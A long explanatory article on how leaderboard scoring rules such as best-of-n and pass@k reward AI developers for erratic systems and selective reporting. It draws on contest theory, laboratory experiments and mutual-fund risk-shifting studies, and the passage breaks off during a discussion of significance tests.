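# How leaderboard scoring rules affect AI developers' risk-taking and selective reporting

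## How repeated results become one leaderboard score

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a method of marking the answers. Developers quote their rankings when they launch a model, and customers consult the tables when they choose one. A system that takes the same test several times gets several different scores, and an aggregation rule turns these into one number. The rule may, for example, take the plain average, the best result, or the average without the worst result. A system's ranking depends on this step as well as on its quality, but the table does not usually show it. Under some rules, a developer can gain by building a more erratic system, or by making many attempts and not reporting the failures.

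*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes a simple method for ranking models. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let model builders use the training set however they like, and rank the models on the test set. The well-known benchmark MMLU has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and technology chief executives report their companies' results on it to shareholders. According to Hardt's book, competing for leaderboard positions has been the main way machine learning advances. If so, a flaw in a scoring rule can misdirect a good deal of work.

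Many current benchmarks test agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with software tools. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, supplies most of the vocabulary. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a success criterion. A trial, or attempt, is one try at a task. A grader is the logic that marks the attempt, and for coding tasks it usually runs software tests. A run is one complete pass through the benchmark, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. An entry is whatever the developer submits, which for an agent includes the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools.

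### Why the same system scores differently each time

A language model writes by drawing each next token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely candidate. At temperature zero the model always picks that candidate, but its output can still vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each in identical configurations and got varying scores even at temperature zero. The causes include rounding in arithmetic, parallel processing and the way servers batch requests. Any of these can change one token, and the difference grows because the agent continues from the altered text. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solution strategies.

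Scores also depend on the conditions under which a test is run. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, list different chips, different numerical precision, servers that silently cut off a long prompt, and files left over from an earlier trial. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical computer work, with the same model, scaffold and tasks, and varied only the computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest setting and the unlimited one. Under tight limits, the test system killed some attempts over a brief spike in memory use, while generous limits let agents install large software packages and solve tasks they otherwise could not. The engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure this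 formally. A developer who knows about the memory allowance can choose it, so its effect on the score is not really luck.

Training is also random. A developer typically starts the model with random internal settings and feeds it the data in shuffled order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and changing only the seed produces a different model with a different score.

One distinction matters for everything that follows. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise of repeated attempts from the luck of which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. With $M$ tasks and $N$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

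$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{q}{NM}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success probability from task to task and $q$ is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. A developer who reruns a finished system on a fixed benchmark therefore redraws only the attempt noise. To redraw the luck of the tasks, the developer has to submit a different model, for instance one from a new seed.

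### The rules in words and symbols

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the results of one entry, and let $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$ be the same results in ascending order. For pass-or-fail tests with $T$ tasks, let $p_i$ be the chance that an attempt at task $i$ succeeds.

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of all $n$ results | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$ |
| Best-of-n | The highest of $n$ results | $x_{(n)}$ |
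| Drop-worst | The average after removing the lowest $r$ results | $\frac{1}{n-r}\sum_{j=r+1}^{n} x_{(j)}$ |
| Worst-of-k | The lowest of $k$ results | $x_{(1)}$, with $n=k$ |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$ |
| pass^k | The chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, averaged over tasks | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^k$ |

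The last two rules, pass@k and pass^k, apply the maximum and minimum to each task separately. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the best of $k$ attempts is 1 whenever any attempt succeeds, so pass@k is the expected best of $k$ attempts. Pass^k is the expected worst, since it requires every attempt to succeed. Safety tests often use the minimum too, by counting a failure if any of $k$ attempts causes harm.

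For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time at a task, El Filali and Bedar put pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) at about 97% and pass^3 (success in all three) at 34.3%. These formulas apply to each task separately, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that putting a benchmark's overall average into them generally doesn't give the benchmark's actual pass@3 or pass^3. For example, two systems both average 70% if one always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never the rest, while the other has a 70% chance at every task. The first scores 70% on both measures, while the second scores about 97% on pass@3 and 34% on pass^3.

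### Why a maximum rewards spread

Suppose an entry's results are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the entry's spread). Each result is then $\mu+\sigma z$, where $z$ is a draw from the standard bell curve with average 0 and spread 1. Stretching and shifting all the draws together does not alter which of them is largest, so

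$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + m_n\sigma, \qquad m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi$ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of $z$. The integral adds up the cases in which one draw lands at $z$ and the other $n-1$ fall below it, and the factor $n$ is needed because any of the draws may be the highest. The curve is symmetrical, so the expected worst result is $\mu - m_n\sigma$, and the expected distance from worst to best is $2m_n\sigma$.

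Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, computes that distance as 1.128 for two draws, 2.326 for five and 5.015 for a hundred. Halving these figures gives $m_n$. For very small samples, the ranges in *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) give the exact values $m_2 = 1/\sqrt{\pi}$ and $m_3 = 3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$.

In a hypothetical example, a steady system averages 70 with a spread of 1, and a volatile one averages 68 with a spread of 4.

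| $n$ | $m_n$ | Steady, expected best | Volatile, expected best | Steady, expected worst | Volatile, expected worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.00 | 68.00 | 70.00 | 68.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 70.56 | 70.26 | 69.44 | 65.74 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 70.85 | 71.39 | 69.15 | 64.61 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.16 | 72.65 | 68.84 | 63.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 71.54 | 74.16 | 68.46 | 61.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.51 | 78.03 | 67.49 | 57.97 |

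Under the mean, the steady system leads by 2 points, however many runs are averaged. The volatile system leads by 1.5 points under best-of-5 and trails by more than 5 points under worst-of-5. Under best-of-n, the volatile system takes the lead once its 3 points of extra spread, multiplied by $m_n$, exceed its 2-point deficit. This requires $m_n$ to be greater than 2/3, which first happens with three runs.

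Under best-of-$n$, an extra point of spread adds $m_n$ points to the expected score, whereas an extra point of average adds exactly 1. For $n=5$, $m_n$ is 1.16, so a developer who could raise either by one point with the same effort would gain more by raising the spread. For $n=2$, raising the average would gain more. Drop-worst also rewards spread, but less strongly.

The contrast is sharper when there is a record to beat. Suppose the top score on the leaderboard is 75. The steady system reaches 75 in about one run in 3.5 million, while the volatile system reaches it in 4% of runs and has about an 18% chance of reaching it at least once in five runs.

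Real scores don't fully meet the formula's assumptions. No score can exceed 100%, which limits the gain from spread near the top of the scale. Results may also be correlated, and probably are when a developer submits several close variants of one model. If every pair of results has correlation $r$, the bonus shrinks to $m_n\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$, so ten variants with a correlation of 0.75 get half the bonus of ten independent systems with the same individual spread.

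### The winner's curse

A leaderboard ranks the highest score first, so it selects a maximum even when every developer submits a single honest result. When scores are noisy, the top entry tends to be both good and lucky, so its observed score tends to exceed its true average. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The same arithmetic applies when the $n$ results come from $n$ entries. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a choice among three options using noisy estimates. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average, which is $m_3$ again. True differences between the options reduce this shortfall. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the expected shortfall is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time; at three standard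 deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The shortfall is therefore largest when entries are close in quality, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

It also affects steady and volatile entries unequally. If each of the two invented systems gets one run, the volatile one still scores higher about 31% of the time. In those cases, its score overstates its true average by about 4.4 points.

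*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on real leaderboards for 14 benchmarks. It split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The leader's score on the half used for ranking differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.38 points. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on the whole, so the overstatement on the full leaderboards is smaller. The paper's estimates for the top position range from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a LiveBench instruction-following test, which has 50. Halving the overstatement takes roughly four times as many tasks.

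The noise in these estimates comes from the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues take each model's published answers as given, so variation between runs has to be assessed separately. They list selective reporting among the biases that can add to the winner's curse. The curse can therefore occur without misconduct or strategy, although a developer who understands it can use it.

### Selecting results, adding spread, changing what is built

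The simplest way to raise a score without improving the system is to select results. Suppose a developer runs the steady system five times and publishes only the highest score, about 71.2. The system did achieve that score, but a reader who takes it for the average will be about 1.2 points too high. This is selective reporting, which means publishing some results and withholding others based on how they turned out.

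Adding spread, or variance-seeking, means choosing a more variable option because the scoring rule rewards high results more than it penalizes low ones. A developer who replaces the steady system with the volatile one under best-of-5 is doing this. The strategy works even if the developer publishes all five results, as long as the table ranks systems by the top one. Developers don't always have a simple setting for increasing spread. Raising the temperature, for example, did not increase it for the open coding model DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average of 20.4% at temperature zero and 31.4% at temperature one, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point in both cases.

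Third, the developer may change the system itself. Pass@k rewards training a system that offers varied candidate answers, while pass^k rewards training one that answers correctly every time. Such a change may meet users' needs or be useless to them, depending on how well the scoring rule matches the way they use the system.

A single high score can come from selective reporting, more variable results, or a better system. Rerunning the test helps to distinguish these explanations. If the developer only selected which results to report, an outsider's reruns will average the system's usual score. If the developer made the results more variable, the new scores will be just as spread out, and the best will again be high, but the average will be no better than before. A higher average in the new runs points to a better system, at least on those tasks. A system built to produce varied answers is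 harder to identify because it looks from the outside like one that is merely erratic. The value of that variety depends on what a user can do with it.

### When a best-of-n score is fair

A best-of-n score is legitimate where the user can also try $n$ times and recognise the best result. El Filali and Bedar give code generation and brainstorming as examples, since a person can look over several outputs and pick one. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, recommending pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents whose users expect consistent behaviour. A programmer with a good set of tests can request ten patches and keep one that passes, but someone who asks the same legal question ten times may get ten different answers and cannot choose among them without already knowing the law.

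Milletarì and Kundu point out that retries can also be undesirable on long tasks, which take a lot of time and computing power. And some actions take effect before anyone can choose among the attempts, as when an agent refunds the wrong customer.

Even where retrying is easy, the $n$ in the score has to count something the user can repeat. Attempts at one task meet this requirement, but complete benchmark runs don't, because the best of five runs reflects good luck across hundreds of unrelated tasks, which a customer with one task cannot reproduce. Seeds and model variants are an intermediate case. The developer can release the highest-scoring variant to customers, but the part of its score that came from luck on the test will not recur on their own tasks.

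## What contest theory predicts when only rank is rewarded

A volatile system can benefit from being ranked even when every entry gets a single run. The volatile system in the earlier example averages 2 points less than the steady one, yet it finishes ahead about 31% of the time. Whether its developer should want that volatility depends on the number of rivals and how many places are rewarded. Economists study this question in contest theory, the branch of economics that covers competitions for prizes. They first modeled luck as outside contestants' control, and later let contestants choose how much risk to take.

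### Pay by rank, with luck outside anyone's control

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) compares paying workers for their output with paying them prizes by rank. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, though his skills have not tripled. Lazear and Rosen interpret the raise as the prize in a contest that motivates everyone below him to work.

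Two workers compete in their basic model. Worker $j$ produces $q_j=\mu_j+\varepsilon_j$, where $\mu_j$ is skill, which the worker acquires at a rising cost $C(\mu_j)$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is luck with average zero and spread $\sigma$. The higher output earns the prize $W_1$ and the lower one earns $W_2$, whatever the margin. Worker $j$ therefore beats worker $k$ with probability $G(\mu_j-\mu_k)$, where $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the difference between their luck. Each worker adds skill until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. If both workers have the same costs, they end up at the same level, where

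$$C'(\mu)=(W_1-W_2)\,g(0), \qquad g(0)=\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\ \text{ for bell-curve luck.}$$

The density $g(0)$ measures how often the two workers finish so close together that slightly more skill would decide the result. An extra tenth of a point of skill raises a worker's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points at a spread of 1, but only 0.7 percentage points at a spread of 4. The employer can compensate by widening the gap between the prizes. Lazear and Rosen show that with the right gap, workers who are indifferent to risk invest the same amount as they would if paid per unit of output.

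They state in a footnote that the worker has no choice over $\sigma$. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let contestants choose both the average and the spread of their output. The only equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone) then has excessive risk and little effort. The formula above shows why. Two equal contestants each win half the time at any spread, so extra risk doesn't reduce their chances. It also makes skill matter less, so both can invest less in it. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) describes this as a shared incentive to obscure differences in effort. It adds that overconfident contestants may take less risk than rational ones, since each believes he is the favourite.

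### The leader and the trailing contestant

A favourite's caution follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose one contestant's average is $d$ points below another's, and their results are independent and follow bell curves with spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The gap between their results then has a spread of $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$, so the trailing contestant wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

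If the trailing contestant's average is $d=2$ below the leader's and both spreads are 1, its chance of winning is $\Phi(-1.41)$, or about 8%. If it raises its spread to 4 without improving its average, that chance rises to $\Phi(-0.49)$, or about 31%.

| Trailing contestant's spread | Leader's spread | Trailing contestant wins | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8% | 92% |
| 4 | 1 | 31% | 69% |
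| 1 | 4 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 4 | 36% | 64% |

The trailing contestant does better with the higher spread and the leader with the lower one, whatever the other does. Even unlimited risk raises the trailing contestant's chance of winning only towards 50%, because the result then approaches a coin toss. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) reaches the same conclusion in a broader setting: a contestant should maximise variability from a weak position and minimise it from a strong one. A position can be weak because of a low average, a handicap or poor earlier rounds.

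The calculation assumes that the two contestants' luck is independent. But entries on one benchmark attempt the same tasks, so an odd batch of questions may help or hurt all of them together. If the two contestants' results had a correlation of 0.5, the trailing contestant's chance of winning would fall from 8% to about 2%. A developer that is behind therefore gains little from copying the leader's design and hoping for better luck, and needs an approach whose results are less correlated with the leader's.

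### Many rivals and one prize

A strong contestant prefers to play safe only when it has few rivals. In the next calculation, the strong contestant averages one point more than every rival, each rival's scores have a spread of 1, and only first place counts.

| Rivals | Chance of first place at spread 1 | Chance of first place at spread 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 60% |
| 9 | 34% | 45% |
| 99 | 8% | 35% |

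Extra spread lowers the contestant's chance of winning against one rival but more than quadruples it when there are 99. The contestant is still better on average than each of the others, but to win it has to beat the highest score among them. The best of 99 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.5, which is 1.5 points above the contestant's own average.

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, study contests that reward a fixed proportion of contestants. They find that a riskier performance is better when fewer than half win, and a safer one is better when more than half win. If contestants are equally matched and fewer than half win, the score needed to win is above the typical result, so more variable results give a contestant a better chance of reaching it. When more than half win, that score is below the typical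 result, and more variability raises the chance of falling short.

### When contestants can choose any gamble

Bell curves limit a contestant to one kind of risk. *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) removes that limit. In the model, $n$ contestants compete for $m$ places. Each contestant is strong with probability $\theta$ and weak otherwise, and knows only its own type. Strong contestants have average performance $\mu_S$, and weak ones have a lower average, $\mu_W$. Each contestant may choose any distribution of performance that has no results below zero and keeps the average for its type. Economists call this a fair gamble. Risk carries no direct penalty, but every chance of a high result requires some chance of a low one.

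Suppose two contestants each average 50 but can choose how much their scores vary. Always scoring exactly 50 is a mistake, because the other contestant can score 51 with probability 50/51 and zero otherwise, which keeps the average at 50 and wins 98% of contests. If one contestant spreads its scores evenly between 0 and 100, a rival's score of $x$ wins with probability $x/100$. Every gamble within that range that averages 50 then wins exactly half the time, so the rival can't improve its odds, and the equilibrium is for both to spread their scores evenly.

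The general argument concerns the shape of $P(x)$, the probability of winning a place with performance $x$. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, derives this shape in three steps.

The function cannot jump, because a jump at some score would mean that contestants tie there with positive probability. Any of them could then beat all the others by moving up slightly, which would barely change its average.

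The curve relating performance to the chance of winning must also be concave, meaning that each further point of performance adds no more to that chance than the point before. If the curve dipped below a straight line between two scores, contestants would do better to gamble between those scores than to aim for one in the middle, so nobody would score in the middle. But within a range where nobody scores, a higher score beats no additional rivals, so the curve would have to be flat there, which contradicts the assumption that it dips.

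Finally, the curve consists of straight pieces. If the curve bent smoothly downwards anywhere, contestants would gain by concentrating their results at a single score in the middle of the bend, which would create the ties that the first step ruled out.

With two types of contestant, only two shapes remain. In a "concession" equilibrium, the curve has a steep lower piece and a flatter upper piece. Weak contestants keep to the lower range and compete with one another, and every strong contestant finishes above every weak one. In a "challenge" equilibrium, a single line runs up from zero, and weak contestants sometimes gamble their way past strong ones. Since the chance of winning is then proportional to performance, a contestant's overall chance is proportional to its average. If strong contestants are $r=\mu_S/\mu_W$ times as able, they win $r$ times as often, and the probability that a winner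 is strong is

$$\Pi=\frac{\theta r}{\theta r+1-\theta}.$$

Neither $n$ nor $m$ appears in this formula.

The equilibrium depends on whether weak contestants challenge the strong ones or concede to them. A weak contestant can always imitate a strong one by playing the strong contestant's strategy with probability $\mu_W/\mu_S$ and scoring zero otherwise. It concedes only if competing for the leftover places gives it a better chance of winning than imitation would. Challenging becomes more attractive when there are more rivals, fewer places or a smaller gap in ability.

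### Why fewer entrants or more winners can help

Suppose half of all contestants are strong, strong contestants are twice as able as weak ones, and only one contestant can win. If nobody took risks, a strong contestant would win whenever at least one entered, which would happen 75% of the time with two contestants and 99.6% of the time with eight. If contestants can take whatever risks they like, weak ones take risks that give them a chance of beating strong ones even when only two enter, and the winner is strong 67% of the time however many enter. Fang and Noe show that, in general, adding contestants improves selection only up to some number and has no effect beyond that. When luck is outside the contestants' control, however, adding contestants always raises the winner's expected ability.

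Adding entrants of the same quality wastes effort but does no harm in this model, though adding weaker ones can do harm. If opening the contest reduced the share of strong contestants from a half to a quarter, the formula would put the winner's chance of being strong at 40%. Hvide and Kristiansen (2003) had earlier found an example in which a larger field lowered the winner's expected ability, but their contestants could choose only between two fixed strategies. Fang and Noe's version does not depend on that restriction.

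The number of places also matters. Fang and Noe analyze a contest with eight entrants and the same abilities, and score it by the expected number of strong winners minus the expected number of weak ones.

| Places | Strong and weak winners, no risk-taking | Net score | Strong and weak winners, free risk-taking | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 and 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.33 |
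| 4 | 3.453 and 0.547 | 2.91 | 2.667 and 1.333 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3.816 and 1.184 | 2.63 | 3.333 and 1.667 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 3.961 and 2.039 | 1.92 | 3.961 and 2.039 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 3.996 and 3.004 | 0.99 | 3.996 and 3.004 | 0.99 |

Without risk-taking, four places are best, which is also the expected number of strong contestants. With risk-taking, six are best, even though the sixth place goes to a weak contestant about 85% of the time, because adding it stops weak contestants from gambling. With five places, a weak contestant wins about 42% of the time by challenging and would win only 30% by conceding. With six, conceding wins 51% of the time and challenging 50%. The organiser then gets nearly all of the strong contestants, along with two weak ones. The share of winners who are strong does not rise (66%, against 67% before), so the gain matters to an organiser who wants to find every strong contestant,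 and much less to one who needs only one.

Two extensions of the model are relevant to benchmarks. A ceiling on scores leaves the results about selection unchanged, provided it is at or above the strong contestants' average. When contestants can raise their ability through effort, the weak challenge more readily if the effort required rises steeply with ability, because this narrows the gap between the two types. Suppose strong contestants need half as much effort as weak ones to reach any given ability. If effort rises with the square of ability, the strong are twice as able in equilibrium, but if it rises with the fifth power, they are only 1.19 times as able. The probability that the winner is strong is 67% in the first case and 54% in the second.

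### How the prize schedule shapes risk

In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) study how the organiser divides the prize money. They build on a model by Seel and Strack (2013), in which each player privately watches a randomly moving balance and decides when to stop. A player whose balance hits zero is bankrupt. The balance may also drift up or down on average, so gambling for longer can itself gain or lose money. Seel and Strack gave the whole prize to the player with the highest balance and found that even a slight downward drift could cause large average losses, because players kept gambling for rank while the drift reduced their balances.

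Nutz and Zhang allow any schedule that pays higher ranks at least as much as lower ones. They call one schedule more unequal than another if the top rank, the top two ranks, the top three and so on each receive at least as large a share of the total. Under a more unequal schedule, contestants gamble for longer and their results have a riskier spread.

Their formulas illustrate the size of the effect for ten identical players with no drift and a starting balance of 100. With one prize, a player's final balance in equilibrium is $1000\,U^9$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The average is still 100, but half of all balances are below 2, and the highest of the ten averages about 526. With nine equal prizes and nothing for last place, the average is again 100, half of all balances are above 110, and the highest averages about 111.

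The best prize schedule therefore depends on which result the organiser cares about. For the expected top result, a single prize is best under any drift. For the average result, a single prize is best if the drift is upward, and equal prizes for everyone but the last are best if it is downward. The best schedule for an intermediate rank can be less intuitive. With ten contestants and no drift, for example, paying the first seven equally is best for the median (fifth-place) result.

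Balances in this model are real money, so an organiser who wants a high maximum balance actually gets one. The same holds for a leaderboard when developers take risks by trying unproven designs that may turn out to be excellent, but not when the risk comes from measurement error, because a lucky test score doesn't benefit users.

*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) makes the strongest case for a single prize. Contestants in its model choose how much effort to make and any gamble around that level, and giving everything to the winner produces the most expected effort for a wide range of cost functions. This seems to contradict Hvide's finding of low effort, probably because output in Kim and colleagues' model cannot fall below zero. A contestant who wants a better chance of a very high result therefore has to raise their average output, which takes effort. Hvide's assumptions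 let contestants add so much noise that effort hardly affects the outcome. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an organiser who dislikes variable output may still prefer to share the prize.

### What people do in laboratory contests

Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, tested how the share of winners affected the choices of 237 people in fixed groups of three. Each participant fired an imaginary cannon, and the longest shot won. Participants could pay to move the cannon forward, which raised their average distance, or to lengthen its barrel, which widened the spread of their shots in both directions. They could buy from 0 to 30 units of either change, and $x$ units cost $x^2/20$ Danish crowns. The prizes always totalled 360 crowns, and every group played under four different ways of dividing that sum.

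| Prizes for first, second and third | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted added spread | Observed added spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |

Going from one winner to two cut the added spread by almost a third and made no significant difference to effort. The drop in spread agrees with the theory in direction but not in size. Participants bought much less spread than predicted under winner-take-all, the only scheme in which buying it made sense, and they bought some under the other schemes. Part of these unneeded purchases may be error, since nobody could buy less than zero. Purchases fell over the rounds under every scheme except winner-take-all, which supports this reading. Participants who spent more on effort also tended to spend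 more on spread, so an organiser who excluded the biggest risk-takers might also lose the hardest workers.

Other participants took risks that could only lower their chance of winning. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 students 100 units in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any number of them in a lottery with a 20% chance of success. The student with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize. In a group of four, a student who bets less than the others wins whenever all three rivals lose their bets, which happens 51% of the time, while a student who bets more has to win the lottery to take the prize. Betting nothing is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do.

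The average bet was 17.8 units in groups of two and 36.7 in groups of four. When Eriksen and Kvaløy told groups of four how many units each round's winner had finished with, the average rose to just over 50, and about nine in ten students bet something in the first round. The winners they heard about had often taken a gamble that succeeded. A public leaderboard also displays its winners, so developers may overrate risky methods even where the scoring rule gives no reason to use them. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) found a related effect in a forecasting game where participants could check evidence before each guess. When participants learned about their rivals' strategies or scores, those on competitive pay checked less than those on noncompetitive pay. Without that information, competitive pay could lead to more checking.

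Rankings may increase risk-taking even when no money depends on them. In experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018, *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*) found that rankings increased risk-taking among professionals who were behind. *Social motives and risk-taking in investment decisions* points out that these rankings were anonymous and unpaid, and that students did not react to them. Evidence from mutual funds, where rank affects pay, is more mixed.

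### How well the assumptions fit AI leaderboards

The assumption that contestants can freely choose the spread of their results only partly fits AI development. A fund manager can quickly swap a stable stock for a volatile one, but AI developers often have to take more risk by trying an untested training method or an unusual scaffold, which takes time and computing power. Andersson and colleagues draw the same contrast between picking stocks and designing original products, and they made spread costly in their experiment for this reason. Risky designs may also score lower on average, which corresponds to a downward drift in Nutz and Zhang's model. Both points suggest that developers will gamble less than Fang and Noe predict.

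Developers can see the current scores, submit when they like and return with another version, rather than competing once and at the same moment. The score to beat is then a known number instead of a random draw. Greater spread in scores helps a developer whose average is below the top score and hurts one whose average is above it, which is the two-player result with the leader's spread set to zero.

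Developers are also rewarded for more than rank. Most tables print scores next to ranks, so customers can see when first and second place are only half a point apart. Customers also use the products, and they may later leave a developer whose top-ranked system is erratic. These considerations matter most to developers with paying customers. The theory fits much better for a little-known laboratory that needs one striking result to attract attention or investment, especially when a table has hundreds of entries and only the top ones get publicity.

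Risk becomes more attractive when developers can test privately and discard the failures, which the models don't allow. In a fair gamble, the chance of a high result comes with the chance of a low one that everybody sees. A developer who tests privately can hide the low results. In the earlier example, the contestant who trails by 2 points, with both spreads at 1, wins 8% of the time. If it makes five private runs and enters the best against a single run by the leader, it wins about 24% of the time. If it also raises its spread to 4, it wins about 82% of the time.

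## Mutual funds and the annual performance ranking

A mutual fund pools savers' money and invests it in shares or bonds. Newspapers and rating firms rank funds by return, and managers can follow their standing through the year, so the market resembles an annual contest ending in December. Economists have studied this contest since the 1990s, partly because funds must report their returns and holdings, which lets outsiders estimate how much risk a manager took and when. They have mainly studied risk shifting, in which a manager changes a portfolio's risk in response to ranking or pay rather than investment prospects.

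### Why a fund's reward is convex

Fund companies usually charge a percentage of the money they manage, so they profit from attracting investors as well as from investing well. Sirri and Tufano (1998) found that the best performers receive most of the new money, while poor performers lose little. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001) treat this result as well established in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*. In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, Chevalier and Ellison (1997) estimated the shape of the relationship between returns and new money for 1982 to 1992 and concluded that it gives managers reasons to change how much risk they take.

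Economists call such a reward convex, meaning that each further point of performance brings in more money than the point before. Suppose a fund with an average return attracts no new money, one that beats the average by 10 points attracts $300 million, and one that falls 10 points short loses $50 million. A manager who swaps an average portfolio for one with an even chance of the other two results exposes investors to more risk for the same expected return, but brings in $125 million of new money on average. At a 1% fee, that is worth $1.25 million a year to the company.

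### The finding that losing funds raise their risk

A fund manager who trails in July has only a few months left to catch up, while one who is ahead has a lead to protect. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) tested whether this difference affects how much risk managers take. They studied data from 1976 to 1991 on 334 growth-oriented funds, which buy shares in companies they expect to grow quickly.

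Each year they split the funds at the median return for the first seven months, calling the lower half losers and the upper half winners. Then they compared how much each fund's monthly returns varied before and after the split:

$$\text{volatility ratio}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of returns, August to December}}{\text{standard deviation of returns, January to July}}$$

A ratio of 1.2 means the fund's returns varied 20% more in the later months. A turbulent autumn can raise every fund's ratio, so Brown and colleagues compared each fund's ratio with the median. If mid-year rank were unrelated to later risk, a quarter of all funds would be losers with above-median ratios. Goriaev and colleagues give the observed share for the first and last three years of the tests. The other shares in this table follow from it because the funds are split at the median by both rank and ratio.

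| Period | Losers, high ratio | Losers, low ratio | Winners, high ratio | Winners, low ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1982 | 22.43% | 27.57% | 27.57% | 22.43% |
| 1989–1991 | 31.22% | 18.78% | 18.78% | 31.22% |

In the last three years, 62% of losers had a high ratio, against 38% of winners. Across the whole period the difference was statistically significant, and it remained so when Brown and colleagues moved the split to the end of June or compared only the top and bottom quarters. But it came entirely from the later years. In the first half of the period, winners were slightly more likely than losers to have a high ratio, though the difference was not significant. Brown and colleagues linked the change to the industry's growth and to investors' increasing attention to performance.

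The method measures only relative risk, so losers could have a higher ratio because they took more risk or because winners took less. An early draft of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2011) reports that both groups raised their risk in the original data, and that losers raised it more.

### Why later studies disagreed

Monthly data give only five returns for estimating a fund's late-year volatility, and such estimates are typically off by about a third of the true value. Busse therefore applied the same method to the daily returns of 230 funds from 1985 to 1995. When he combined the daily returns into monthly ones, he got much the same result as Brown and colleagues. When he used the daily returns, the effect was not significant over the whole period or in most parts of it.

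Goriaev and colleagues found a more basic problem in the test of significance. The usual statistic is

$$Q=16N(f-0.25)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of funds and $f$ is the share that are losers with high ratios. If funds' results are independent once common market movements have been removed, chance alone produces a $Q$ above 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 300 funds and a share of 28%, $Q$ is 4.32, which looks significant. But many funds hold similar shares or belong to the same company. If the 300 funds were really 30 groups whose members moved in step, the right value of $N$ would be 30, and $Q$ would be an unremarkable 0.43.

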